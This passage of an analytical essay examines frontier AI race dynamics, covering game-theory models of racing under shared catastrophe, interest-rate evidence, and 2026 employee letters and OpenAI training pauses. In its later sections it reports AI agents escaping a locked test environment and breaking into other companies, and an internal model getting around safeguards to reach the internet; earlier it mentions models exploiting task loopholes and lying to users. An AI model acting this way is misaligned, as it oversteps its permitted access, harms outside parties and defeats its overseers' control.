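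O'Donovan and colleagues reported a 7.6% response rate for their survey, counting everyone who started the questionnaire. AI Impacts put the rate at 4%, which fits the 4,260 usable answers from 99,516 invitations. More than three-quarters of the survey's respondents worked in universities or research organizations. The 3.4% figure is therefore weak evidence about the few thousand people who train the most advanced models.

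### Large benefits and careful building

People who think the risk is substantial have given several reasons for continuing. Amodei began as a biologist looking for treatments for diseases that had affected his family, and he joined the AI field in 2014 because he thought AI would become the fastest way to find such treatments. He also expects it to reduce poverty and speed up science. If he is right, stopping would lead to deaths too, because treatments would arrive later.

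The main objection is that going slower would postpone most of these benefits, while a disaster could end them for good. Suppose advanced AI would save 10 million lives a year and a disaster would kill all 8 billion people alive. A year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of disaster by more than an eighth of a percentage point. These figures are invented, but anyone who cites the benefits as a reason for haste has to argue that a delay would make AI hardly any safer. Under the halt Scher and colleagues propose, people could also keep using today's AI and would lose only what future systems might add.

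Amodei also argues that the risk depends on how developers build AI. They can test it for dangerous uses, train it carefully, look inside it to see what it is doing and hold it back when something looks wrong. They can also use well-built AI to defend against systems that others built carelessly. If all this works, a careful company can get the benefits without taking a large risk.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks Amodei asserted this without arguing for it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he agreed that good safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but doubted that competent management and moderate caution would be enough for superintelligence. Scher and colleagues point out that developers can't say with certainty why a model made a particular choice, and haven't managed to stop models from exploiting loopholes in their tasks or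 lying to users. They think companies that haven't solved these easier problems are unlikely to solve the harder ones in time.

### The "Race to the Top"

A careful developer does more good if it can also make others careful. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", in which a company gets competitors to adopt good practices by making those practices popular. He says Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom came because of something responsible the company did. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why, and says that after a few have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in doing what Anthropic did. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect, and competitors can copy any safety methods that Anthropic publishes.

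The argument for being at the frontier, among the companies with the most advanced AI, follows from this, because few people would turn down a job at a leading laboratory for a minor one, and rivals have little reason to copy a company that is losing. Amodei concluded that the overall risk could be lower with Anthropic than without it. In the condition for taking part, this means he thinks Anthropic's Δp is negative.

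He acknowledges "a real tension", because a company that is ahead also speeds up the whole field. Suppose the industry would run a 10% risk of disaster without the careful company. The company's example reduces this to 8%, but its own models add 1 point. The company then makes the world safer only if the extra competition adds less than 1 more point. If its success makes rivals rush enough to add 3 points, the risk ends up at 12%. Nobody can observe which case is closer to the truth.

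Mowshowitz accepts that the recruiting effect exists, but thinks Anthropic encourages its rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practices. He considers this a bad exchange because even Anthropic's practices are, in his view, far from adequate. He points out that Amodei himself says the method still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may also praise its safety work whether or not it influenced them.

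Another critic, CA23, concedes more. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), CA23 writes that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. But CA23 infers from the company's conduct that it plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for safety research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month, which would leave little time for the research.

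### Rivals and authoritarian states

Scher and colleagues report that Musk has indicated he takes part because others would build superintelligence without him. This replacement argument is strong for one company among several with similar abilities. Scher and colleagues estimate that even if every American company stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

But it is a better reason for staying in a race than for entering one. When Musk founded xAI, he added a competitor rather than replacing one, since OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all carried on. Scher and colleagues describe the race as a collective action problem and conclude that it calls for an agreement covering every relevant company and government.

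A related reason for continuing is that authoritarian governments might build powerful AI first. Amodei says democracies must not let this happen, which is partly why he calls a complete stop to AI development undesirable. A dictatorship with far better AI than other countries might be able to dominate them and control its own people more tightly. This reason would justify accepting some danger to avoid another, even if Anthropic were no more careful than OpenAI.

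Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei hasn't shown that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He asks how large a lead would have to be, and how a slightly better model would give a country military dominance when factories, energy and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it. Fear of China also doesn't explain why American companies need to race one another. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while limiting its access to advanced chips.

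### Evidence of sincerity

All these reasons could be true and still not be why anyone continues. A reason is sincere if the person would act differently without it. If Amodei came to believe that careful building didn't reduce the risk and carried on anyway, the reason he gave would turn out to have been a rationalization. No one can observe this directly, but some decisions come close to testing a reason because they require the person to give something up.

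Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defense could use them. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that by waiting, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." By October, Anthropic said that a Chinese model nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws, so the four-month delay was a large part of that lead. Amodei listed nine such decisions, including turning away companies under Chinese control. He also said that rivals use the strictness of Anthropic's biological safeguards as a selling point against it.

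The delay shows that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety in some cases, but it is weak evidence of sincerity. A company that cared only about profit might also have waited, since a wave of attacks using its model could have brought lawsuits and new regulation. If a sincere company would delay such a release 70% of the time and a purely commercial one 50% of the time, someone who thought there was a 50% chance that Anthropic was sincere should raise that to only 58%. Amodei also chose the nine examples himself, in reply to a critic. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost and sometimes doesn't, and that outsiders can't always tell when it had no choice.

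As Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's concern was probably genuine but came second to his commercial ambitions: "He is not worried enough to delay going public." Karpf also thought that the rules Amodei proposed would all benefit Anthropic. But someone who sincerely believed that a company must be at the frontier to have influence would also want the money, because training frontier models is very expensive. The share sale fits both explanations, as does supporting rules that one's own company already follows.

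Pay gives staff a strong motive to believe that their work is justified. Karpf noted that Anthropic advertised entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and said competitors were offering top engineers eight or nine figures. If high pay suppressed worry, people in industry should be less worried than academics, but the evidence is mixed. Karanam reported in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that existential risk was the main worry of about the same share of university and industry researchers in the London survey. But those in industry were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because some people who fear AI may refuse to work for these companies, while others may join them to make AI safer.

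Resignations are better evidence of belief, since someone who leaves gives up pay and colleagues. Coxon, who had helped train the models, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives." But his resignation reflects his opinion of his employers as well as how dangerous he thought AI was. The colleague who put the risk above 10% was still at Anthropic. People may stay for the salary, or because they think safety researchers can do more from inside, and their estimate of the risk isn't enough to tell which.

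Private purchases were the most informative evidence about the bankers, but they would be less useful here. Someone who believed there was a 10% chance of extinction within ten years should value a pension payment due in ten years about 10% less, which would hardly change how much most people save. Ordinary saving would therefore not prove that the Anthropic researcher was insincere. It would be stronger evidence of insincerity in someone who claimed to be nearly certain that everyone will be dead by 2036.

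The most informative test may be whether a company stops when it decides it can't continue safely, and that hasn't happened yet. Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely, and CA23 expects the company to pause when it reaches the limit of what it can control. Until then, outsiders can't easily tell a company that intends to stop from one that never will, because both can keep building. They could tell sooner if each company announced in advance which findings would make it stop, and let someone else judge whether it had reached them.

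## Models of a race whose disaster would strike everyone, 2013–2026

Some AI executives say they have to keep building because a rival would otherwise build the technology first. Since 2013, researchers have used game theory to work out how risky such a race is when a disaster would strike the losers as well as the winner. The researchers disagree about whether a worse disaster would make the competitors more careful or change nothing.

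### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's ability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

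A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. If a rival succeeds, the others get 1 − e, where e is their "enmity". Losing to a safe rival is as bad as a disaster when e is 1, while the teams don't care who wins when e is 0.

Suppose there are two teams, e and μ are both 1, and nobody knows how capable any team is. If both teams start out completely safe, giving up one percentage point of safety raises either team's chance of winning by one point. The extra chance of winning raises that team's expected payoff by a full point, but the extra danger lowers it by only half a point, since the team wins only half the time. So both teams cut safety until it reaches 50%, where a win is worth half as much and the gain no longer exceeds the loss. With five teams, each wins a fifth of the time, so the extra danger lowers its expected payoff by less, and safety falls to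 20%.

The table gives the risk of disaster when μ is 1, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The modelled race is safest when no team knows how strong any team is, including itself. A team that knows it is weak takes fewer precautions. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a finding consistent with this from a race between human participants.

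When everyone knows everyone's ability, close contests are the most dangerous. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and e is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 50%, the runner-up could win by dropping just below 20%, and would prefer that small chance of success to a rival's victory. The leader therefore lowers its safety level to 30%, where the runner-up couldn't overtake it even by taking no precautions.

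*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that giving every team a payoff of 0 after a disaster assumes that the disaster hurts them all equally. Other models don't assume this. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a team that ignores safety may suffer a setback that doesn't affect its rivals.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a worse disaster makes the race safer. The model has no separate term for the size of the disaster, but size affects e, which is the gap between winning and losing divided by the gap between winning and disaster. If winning is worth 100, losing 0 and a disaster −100, e is 0.5. If a disaster is worth −900 instead, e falls to 0.1, and five teams that know nothing about one another's ability all choose complete safety.

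### How the size of the disaster can cancel out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reached the opposite conclusion with a preemption game, a contest in which each side moves early for fear that a rival will move first. Two developers, which Tan mostly takes to be countries, are deciding whether to deploy AGI. The first to deploy is the leader and pays an investment I. With probability π (pi) the system is safe and yields a prize V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise there is a disaster, and each of them loses D. Their expected payoffs are

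Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A developer wants to lead if the first is larger than the second. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both and cancels out. What remains is

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

Tan calls the figure on the right the preemption threshold, V_P. If the investment is 10, the follower gets nothing, and the system has an 80% chance of being safe, then V_P is 10/0.8, or 12.5. The table shows what happens when the prize is 30.

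| Loss in a disaster (D) | Payoff from moving first | Payoff from following | Advantage of moving first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| 100 | −6 | −20 | 14 |
| 1,000 | −186 | −200 | 14 |

The advantage of moving first is 14 no matter how bad the disaster would be. In the last two rows, both developers would be better off if nobody deployed, which would give each of them 0, but neither can bring that about alone. This is the case where the chance of replacement in the condition for taking part is 1.

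Deploying is worthwhile on its own terms only if the leader expects a gain, which requires

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

This second threshold, V_S, is 37.5 if D is 100 and 262.5 if D is 1,000. When the prize is between 12.5 and V_S, a developer deploys first even though it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". It widens as the disaster gets worse because V_S rises while the lower end stays at 12.5. A planner who cared about both developers would wait until the prize reached 62.5 if D is 100, or 512.5 if D is 1,000, and one who also counted everyone else's losses would wait longer.

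Developers race to win the prize, so sharing it would slow them down. With D at 100, promising the follower 40% of the prize would raise the preemption threshold from 12.5 to 62.5, the level a planner would choose. Tan also suggests that developers put up a deposit of twice D and forfeit it if they deploy without a safety certificate, but admits that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin.

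### The pull of believing oneself safer

Tan then drops the assumption that both developers are equally safe. If the follower gets nothing, the advantage of moving first becomes

π_self × V − I + D(π_self − π_rival)

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". If D is 1,000, a developer that thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 75% chance gains 0.05 × 1,000, or 50, by going first. That is five times the investment, so the developer would deploy even a product worth nothing. It would expect to lose 210 by deploying, but 250 if the rival went first.

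With stakes this high, a developer that believes it is even one percentage point safer than its rivals has enough reason to invest. The more it fears the disaster, the stronger its reason to hurry. Some of the reasons AI executives give for staying at the frontier follow this reasoning.

Two rivals can each believe that the other's system is less safe, but at most one of them is right. If both systems have a 75% chance of being safe, each developer is rushing to prevent a danger that its own system poses equally. The formula can also discourage rushing. A developer that thought its rival's system had an 80% chance of being safe, and its own 75%, should go first only if the prize is above 80. But few companies are likely to think their own system is the less safe one.

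### What if the rival might wait?

The disaster cancels out only because of what Tan assumes will happen if a developer holds back. The follower bears the whole expected loss because the rival deploys anyway, immediately and at the same risk. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability q. If the follower gets nothing, moving first then pays only when

V > (I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D) / π

| Chance that the rival deploys if one waits (q) | Prize needed if D = 100 | Prize needed if D = 1,000 |
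|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 15 | 37.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 137.5 |
| 0% | 37.5 | 262.5 |

The size of the disaster matters in every row except the first. When D is 1,000, even a 10% chance that the rival will hold back triples the prize needed.

Tan contrasts the AI race with a nuclear standoff, where the threshold for a first strike rises with D. A nuclear war would also hurt both sides, but Tan assigns waiting a value of 0 in that case because nobody attacks, which produces exactly the formula for V_S with S = 0. D therefore disappears from the AI case because the rival is certain to deploy. A shared disaster alone would not remove it.

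Tan compares leading and following at the same moment, so the comparison also leaves out the safety both developers would gain if both waited. In the model, safety improves with research time. If two years of research bring the risk of disaster down to 20%, a third would bring it down to 9%. With D at 1,000, that third year would reduce each developer's expected loss by about 110, far more than the 14 a developer gains by moving first when the prize is 30.

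Tan argues that "warning shots", meaning AI disasters that people survive, would do little to slow the race because they would raise estimates of D, which doesn't affect the preemption threshold. But a warning shot might also make developers less confident that their systems are safe. If their estimate of π fell from 80% to 50%, the threshold would rise from 12.5 to 20 even in the original model.

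There are two slips in the algebra. Tan's third proposition says that V_P − V_S grows with D. Since V_S is the one that rises, the growing gap is V_S − V_P. The second proposition gives a condition for the suicide region to exist that includes the prize V, which appears in neither threshold. Setting V_P below V_S actually gives

D > IS / ((1 − 2S)(1 − π))

If the follower gets nothing, any possible disaster creates a suicide region. If the follower gets 20% in the example, D must be above about 17 to create one. Neither slip changes the thresholds.

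### When a greater danger brings restraint

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose whether to develop AGI carefully or to accelerate. The first to succeed gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, the added danger lowers both countries' payoffs by c. Two countries that make the same choice are equally likely to win, but a careful country has only a chance x of beating one that accelerates.

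Suppose A is 100, B is 0 and x is 20%. The table gives one country's expected payoff.

| Its choice | Rival careful, c = 20 | Rival accelerates, c = 20 | Rival careful, c = 50 | Rival accelerates, c = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50 | 0 | 50 | −30 |
| Accelerate | 60 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

When c is 20, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 50, accelerating is better only if the rival accelerates too, so they are in an assurance game. The game changes when c passes (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 30 here.

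Tan's cancellation appears in the two columns where the rival accelerates. In both, the country gains 30 by accelerating, because it bears c whether or not it accelerates. But if the rival is careful, a country that accelerates creates the danger itself, so c counts in full.

A worse disaster also reduces how much the countries need to trust each other. In the example, a country should be careful if it thinks its rival's chance of being careful is above 30/c. This threshold is 60% when c is 50 and 10% when c is 300. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly found that adding existential risks that build up over time to the model could create conditions for cooperation.

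Abraham and colleagues probably make caution look too attractive, because careful development carries no risk of disaster in their model. They also assume that both countries agree on how dangerous acceleration is. Tan objects that they describe the choice before a race begins. Once a race is under way, Tan says, each side should take the other's acceleration as given.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that racing may be justified if the opponent is certain to race. But they find that certainty implausible, and point out that a country's own conduct affects what its opponent does. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing count against it. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race for it could provoke a war or end in loss of control. They conclude that governments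 that want to survive should prefer to cooperate if they can trust each other.

How large does the danger have to be? *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, offers a simple rule. Suppose nothing changes if neither side builds superintelligence. A side that builds it alone gains W if it keeps control, but suffers a loss D with probability p. It does better to hold back, provided the other side does too, when

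p > W / (W + D)

If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk of disaster is enough to offset the expected gain from winning, and if it is 99 times as bad, a 1% risk is enough. Amodei's 2023 estimate of 10–25% would meet either threshold.

But a commenter on the post pointed out that the decision-makers may value winning very highly. A leader who expects superintelligence to cure aging might see a choice between dying in a few decades and living more or less forever. If winning would be as good for him as doom would be bad, the risk has to be above 50% before he prefers a mutual halt to building alone. So two leaders who agree about the risk can be playing different games if they value winning differently.

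Katja Grace has questioned the comparison with an arms race more directly. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Grace urged people who fear a world-ending machine to consider preventing anyone from building one, as well as building a safer one first. Grace later argued in *Time* that someone can at least win a classic arms race, whereas the winner of an AI race may be the AI. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that going fast isn't clearly good even for a selfish developer.

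This can hold even if the rival is certain to race, because a second competitor may make the first one hurry. Joining then makes disaster more likely, so the expected loss from disaster no longer cancels out when a developer compares joining with staying out. Suppose the rival alone would run a 20% risk of disaster, while two developers racing each other would run a 40% risk and have equal chances of winning. With an investment of 10 and D at 1,000, a developer that stays out expects to lose 200. One that joins expects 0.3V − 410, so it should join only if the prize, V, is above 700. If D were 100, a prize above 100 would be enough.

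### Races in which developers can change speed

In practice a developer can slow down, watch its rivals and speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can do this at any moment. In the model, safety research advances at a steady speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

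Suppose racing raises a firm's profits by 6% a year and lowers its rival's by 2%, and safety research moves at half the speed of racing. Each firm's profits then grow by 4% a year if both race, and by 2% if both keep to the pace of safety research. If the risk of disaster is constant whenever the firms are ahead of safety research, there are three possibilities.

- Below 2% a year, the risk is smaller than the growth they would give up by slowing together, so they race.
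- Between 2% and 3%, they may race or keep to the safe speed, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above 3%, unrestrained racing can't last. A firm that slows alone gives up half of its own 6%, and the leader would now do this for a while even against a rival that never slowed.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, danger can deter firms, but the risk needed to do so rises with the profits from racing. If those profits were ten times as large, the firms would need to face a risk of at least 20% a year before pacing, or deliberately limiting their speed, became possible. The firms consider only their own lost profits, so a disaster that killed millions of people would deter them no more than one that only put both out of business.

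Secrecy makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model. In the middle range, firms can keep to the safe speed only if they find out soon enough when a rival has been racing in private. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge made things worse, but the teams in their model chose a safety level only once and could learn only how close the race was. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to cheating, but only if they see it.

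*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories taking AI from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. When the laboratories race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, it takes 69 months and the risk is 4.1%.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of competition so that the laboratories would choose that speed. The model's own findings are the gap between racing and the common rule, and the reasons for it. Each laboratory bears only a third of the danger that its speed adds, and going faster improves its odds of winning the prize. By Gan's average estimate, the contest for the prize explains 65% of the gap in risk, or 44% if racing carries a 25% risk instead of 75%.

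If only one laboratory slowed to the common pace, it would achieve much less than the rule would, because its rivals would slow only part of the way. They would slow all the way to that pace if every laboratory immediately published what it learned about making AI more capable, because then no laboratory could get ahead. In practice, however, laboratories publish after a delay, and publishing also helps competitors abroad.

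### Leaving a market and leaving a race

The AI race differs from a financial bubble, to which people often compare it, because a trader who sells in time escapes the crash, while an AI developer who quits gets almost no protection from the disaster. If selling gave the trader no protection, the loss would cancel out of her decision, as D does in Tan's game, and she would stay for any extra return, however likely the crash. A developer can therefore believe that the danger is far greater than a trader could tolerate and still have a selfish reason to stay.

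Traders also differ from developers in wanting to get out before their peers, which is why fear can drive traders out of a market in a day. When developers leave, the danger falls or stays the same, so each of them benefits if the others go first. One AI researcher's resignation therefore gives the others no selfish reason to hurry after him.

The third difference is that, unlike a trader who bets against a market, someone who bets on human extinction cannot profit from being right, because nobody will be left to pay or collect. The best response for someone who expects extinction is to spend more now and save less, which would raise interest rates if enough people did it.

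### What interest rates say about AI catastrophe

*AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) looks for investors' expectations about AI in real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. It relies on the efficient market hypothesis (EMH), the idea that prices reflect what investors collectively know. The paper argues that the prospect of transformative AI should raise real rates whether it turns out well or badly, because people would save less in either case. They would see less need to save if they expected rapid growth to make them much richer, and less point in saving if they thought AI may kill everyone.

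Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low in January 2023. Chow and colleagues concluded from this that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

A risk of extinction should raise interest rates by about the chance of extinction each year. If savers normally want 2% a year, a 1% chance each year that nobody will be alive to collect should make them want about 3%. A 10% risk of extinction within ten years would therefore add roughly one percentage point to ten-year rates. But the median answer in the large survey of AI researchers, 5% within a century, would add only about 0.05 points, too little to distinguish from the effects of government borrowing and central bank policy. Low rates are therefore some evidence that investors did not expect extinction soon, but they are compatible with the risks that most researchers report.

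Even a large risk might not show up in interest rates. A comment on Chow and colleagues' appendix, *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, argued that investors have a reason to correct share prices but not interest rates. A bank will pay an analyst to find out whether a company is overpriced, but nobody will pay one to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10% so that a client can decide whether to spend his savings.

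An investor could still bet that rates will rise. A promise to pay 100 in 30 years is worth about 55 today at an interest rate of 2% and about 31 at 4%, so if she sold one short at 2%, she would gain about 24 if the rate doubled tomorrow. But she profits only if other investors come to share her fear while there is still time to spend the money. If the catastrophe came without warning, she would have tied up her capital for nothing.

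Interest rates also reflect the saving of hundreds of millions of people, and the few thousand who build the most advanced AI have too little money to move rates. Everyone at the leading AI companies could expect a catastrophe and save accordingly without visibly affecting bond prices.

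## AI staff and executives ask to slow down together, 2023–2026

In several race models, a developer that fears a disaster has a selfish reason to slow down only if its rivals might slow down too. Since 2023, people who work on AI have increasingly asked for a slowdown that everyone would join. Asking is easy, so it matters whether each step required the actor to give anything up, whether outsiders could verify it, and whether it depended on what rivals did.

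### A pause that nobody took

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signers wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that all the important developers would join. They wanted governments to impose one if the companies didn't act quickly.

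No leading laboratory paused. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched xAI that July. Signing didn't require him to give up anything or commit him to stopping alone, because he had only asked for a pause that covered everyone.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he asks what anyone would have done with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive people to any great extent, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn far more from today's models, and that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

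This is a good argument about laboratory research but a weaker one about government. Officials didn't need a more capable model to start working out how to check who was training which models. Three years later, more than a thousand AI employees wrote that the world still lacked the tools to slow AI development deliberately.

### From a shared refusal to a shared request

In February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI signed a joint letter on a narrower issue, the military use of AI. They wrote that pressure on companies works when "none of us know where the others stand." If an official tells each of two companies that the other is about to give in, both may give in for fear of losing the business, even if each would have refused had it known the other would refuse. A public letter makes this tactic harder to use.

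On June 4 Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its successors without meaningful human oversight. This process, called recursive self-improvement, worries people in the industry because each generation of AI could speed up work on the next.

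Opinion moved further on July 21, when OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. About a week later, employees of several rival companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to back international work on tools, both technical and political, for controlling how fast automated AI development advances. They said every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

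The list had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them (24%) anonymous, when akrolsmir (2026), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, saved a copy on July 28 in *Pacing the Frontier*. The total had reached 1,224 by the day after the letter appeared, when Mowshowitz wrote about it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He also quoted Andrew Trask's estimates of the share of employees who had signed, which divided slightly later counts by the number of employees listed on LinkedIn.

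| Employer | Signatures on July 28 | Share of all signatures | Share of the company's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | No estimate |
| Others | 18 | 2% | No estimate |

Trask's figures imply that about 4% of staff at the first three companies signed. Senior people were much more likely to sign. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division all did, as did Amodei. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its wording. Mowshowitz noted that SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, was conspicuously absent.

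### What the letter could and couldn't do

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms." Because the list was public, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta could each see the others' names and knew that the others could see theirs. A confidential survey might have found the same worry among the same people, but they would not have learned who else shared it.

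In the assurance version of the five-firm example, a firm should stop only if it thinks the chance that all four others will stop is above 75%. Suppose it first gives each rival a 70% chance of being willing to stop, independently of the others. The chance that all four are willing is then only 24%. If a letter like this raised its estimate for each rival to 90%, the chance would rise to 66%, which is still too low for the firm to stop.

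Even this may be too generous, because the signers didn't say that they would stop. Mowshowitz, who strongly supports the letter, stressed that it asks for preparation, not a slower pace now. Dean Ball, who signed it as OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said he didn't know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but thought it would be negligent not to have a plan. Someone who hopes never to use the tools could sign alongside Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. The request was mild, which is partly why so many people signed, but it also means readers can infer less from each signature about what the signer would do.

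The vague wording also limited what became common knowledge. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, objected to the phrase "emerging risks". He suspected that ordinary readers would think of models breaking out of test environments, while many signers meant that AI might replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was as ambiguous as possible, but thought this was right because it brought in more signers. As a result, a signer who fears extinction can't tell from the list how many others fear it too.

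Many people signed anonymously, perhaps because they feared for their careers, although some may simply value their privacy. A colleague who sees "Anonymous — Google" learns that someone at Google is worried, but not whom to talk to about it. The list also doesn't show what the other 96% of staff think. Public lists can correct a perception gap, but because the signers are self-selected, readers may also overestimate how many of their colleagues agree.

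Axios called the situation a prisoner's dilemma because a company that slows alone risks falling behind. A company would face the same risk in an assurance game. The letter could help in either case, because it shows companies that others are worried and asks for tools to check and enforce an agreement.

The letter was not binding, and staff whose employers supported it risked fairly little by signing. Schulman wanted more, and said the laboratories should start designing these mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

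### OpenAI stops twice

OpenAI went further on August 18, when it announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it attributed the pause to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety rules. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was also rewriting those rules.

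The pause covered reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that some of the work had resumed by the time of the announcement, but OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned run. It was using smaller runs to observe how its models behaved. It had also set up monitoring meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. This monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Altman said the pause would delay later releases, but not the next one.

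So the pause did hurt OpenAI, and it came at a bad time. Liu reported that investors were disappointed with the company's revenue, which was $6.7 billion in the second quarter, while Anthropic's was over $11.5 billion. But nobody outside OpenAI could check what had stopped or whether the new safeguards worked. Some readers suspected that OpenAI was using safety as an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. They had no evidence, but the pause would have looked much the same from outside if they were right.

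The pause also didn't keep GPT-6 Astra, the model that had helped to cause it, off the market for long. OpenAI had launched Astra by September 11, less than four weeks after the announcement. Siddiqui (2026) reported that day, in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, that Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. OpenAI had also stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription, but only because Astra was using so much computing power.

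A second pause followed in September, when OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) dates this pause from September 20 to October 1. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without a live internet connection and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

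Neither pause depended on what rivals did, but this is weak evidence against the claim that no company can risk slowing down alone, because OpenAI had a private reason to stop. If its models had attacked more companies, OpenAI would have faced most of the lawsuits and lost customers. In terms of the condition for taking part, its own contribution to the danger was large, it would have borne much of the loss, and no competitor would have caused the same harm in its place. A company in that position may stop for a few weeks to repair its own system, yet refuse to stop for months to reduce a danger that every company adds to.

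### Amodei's three steps

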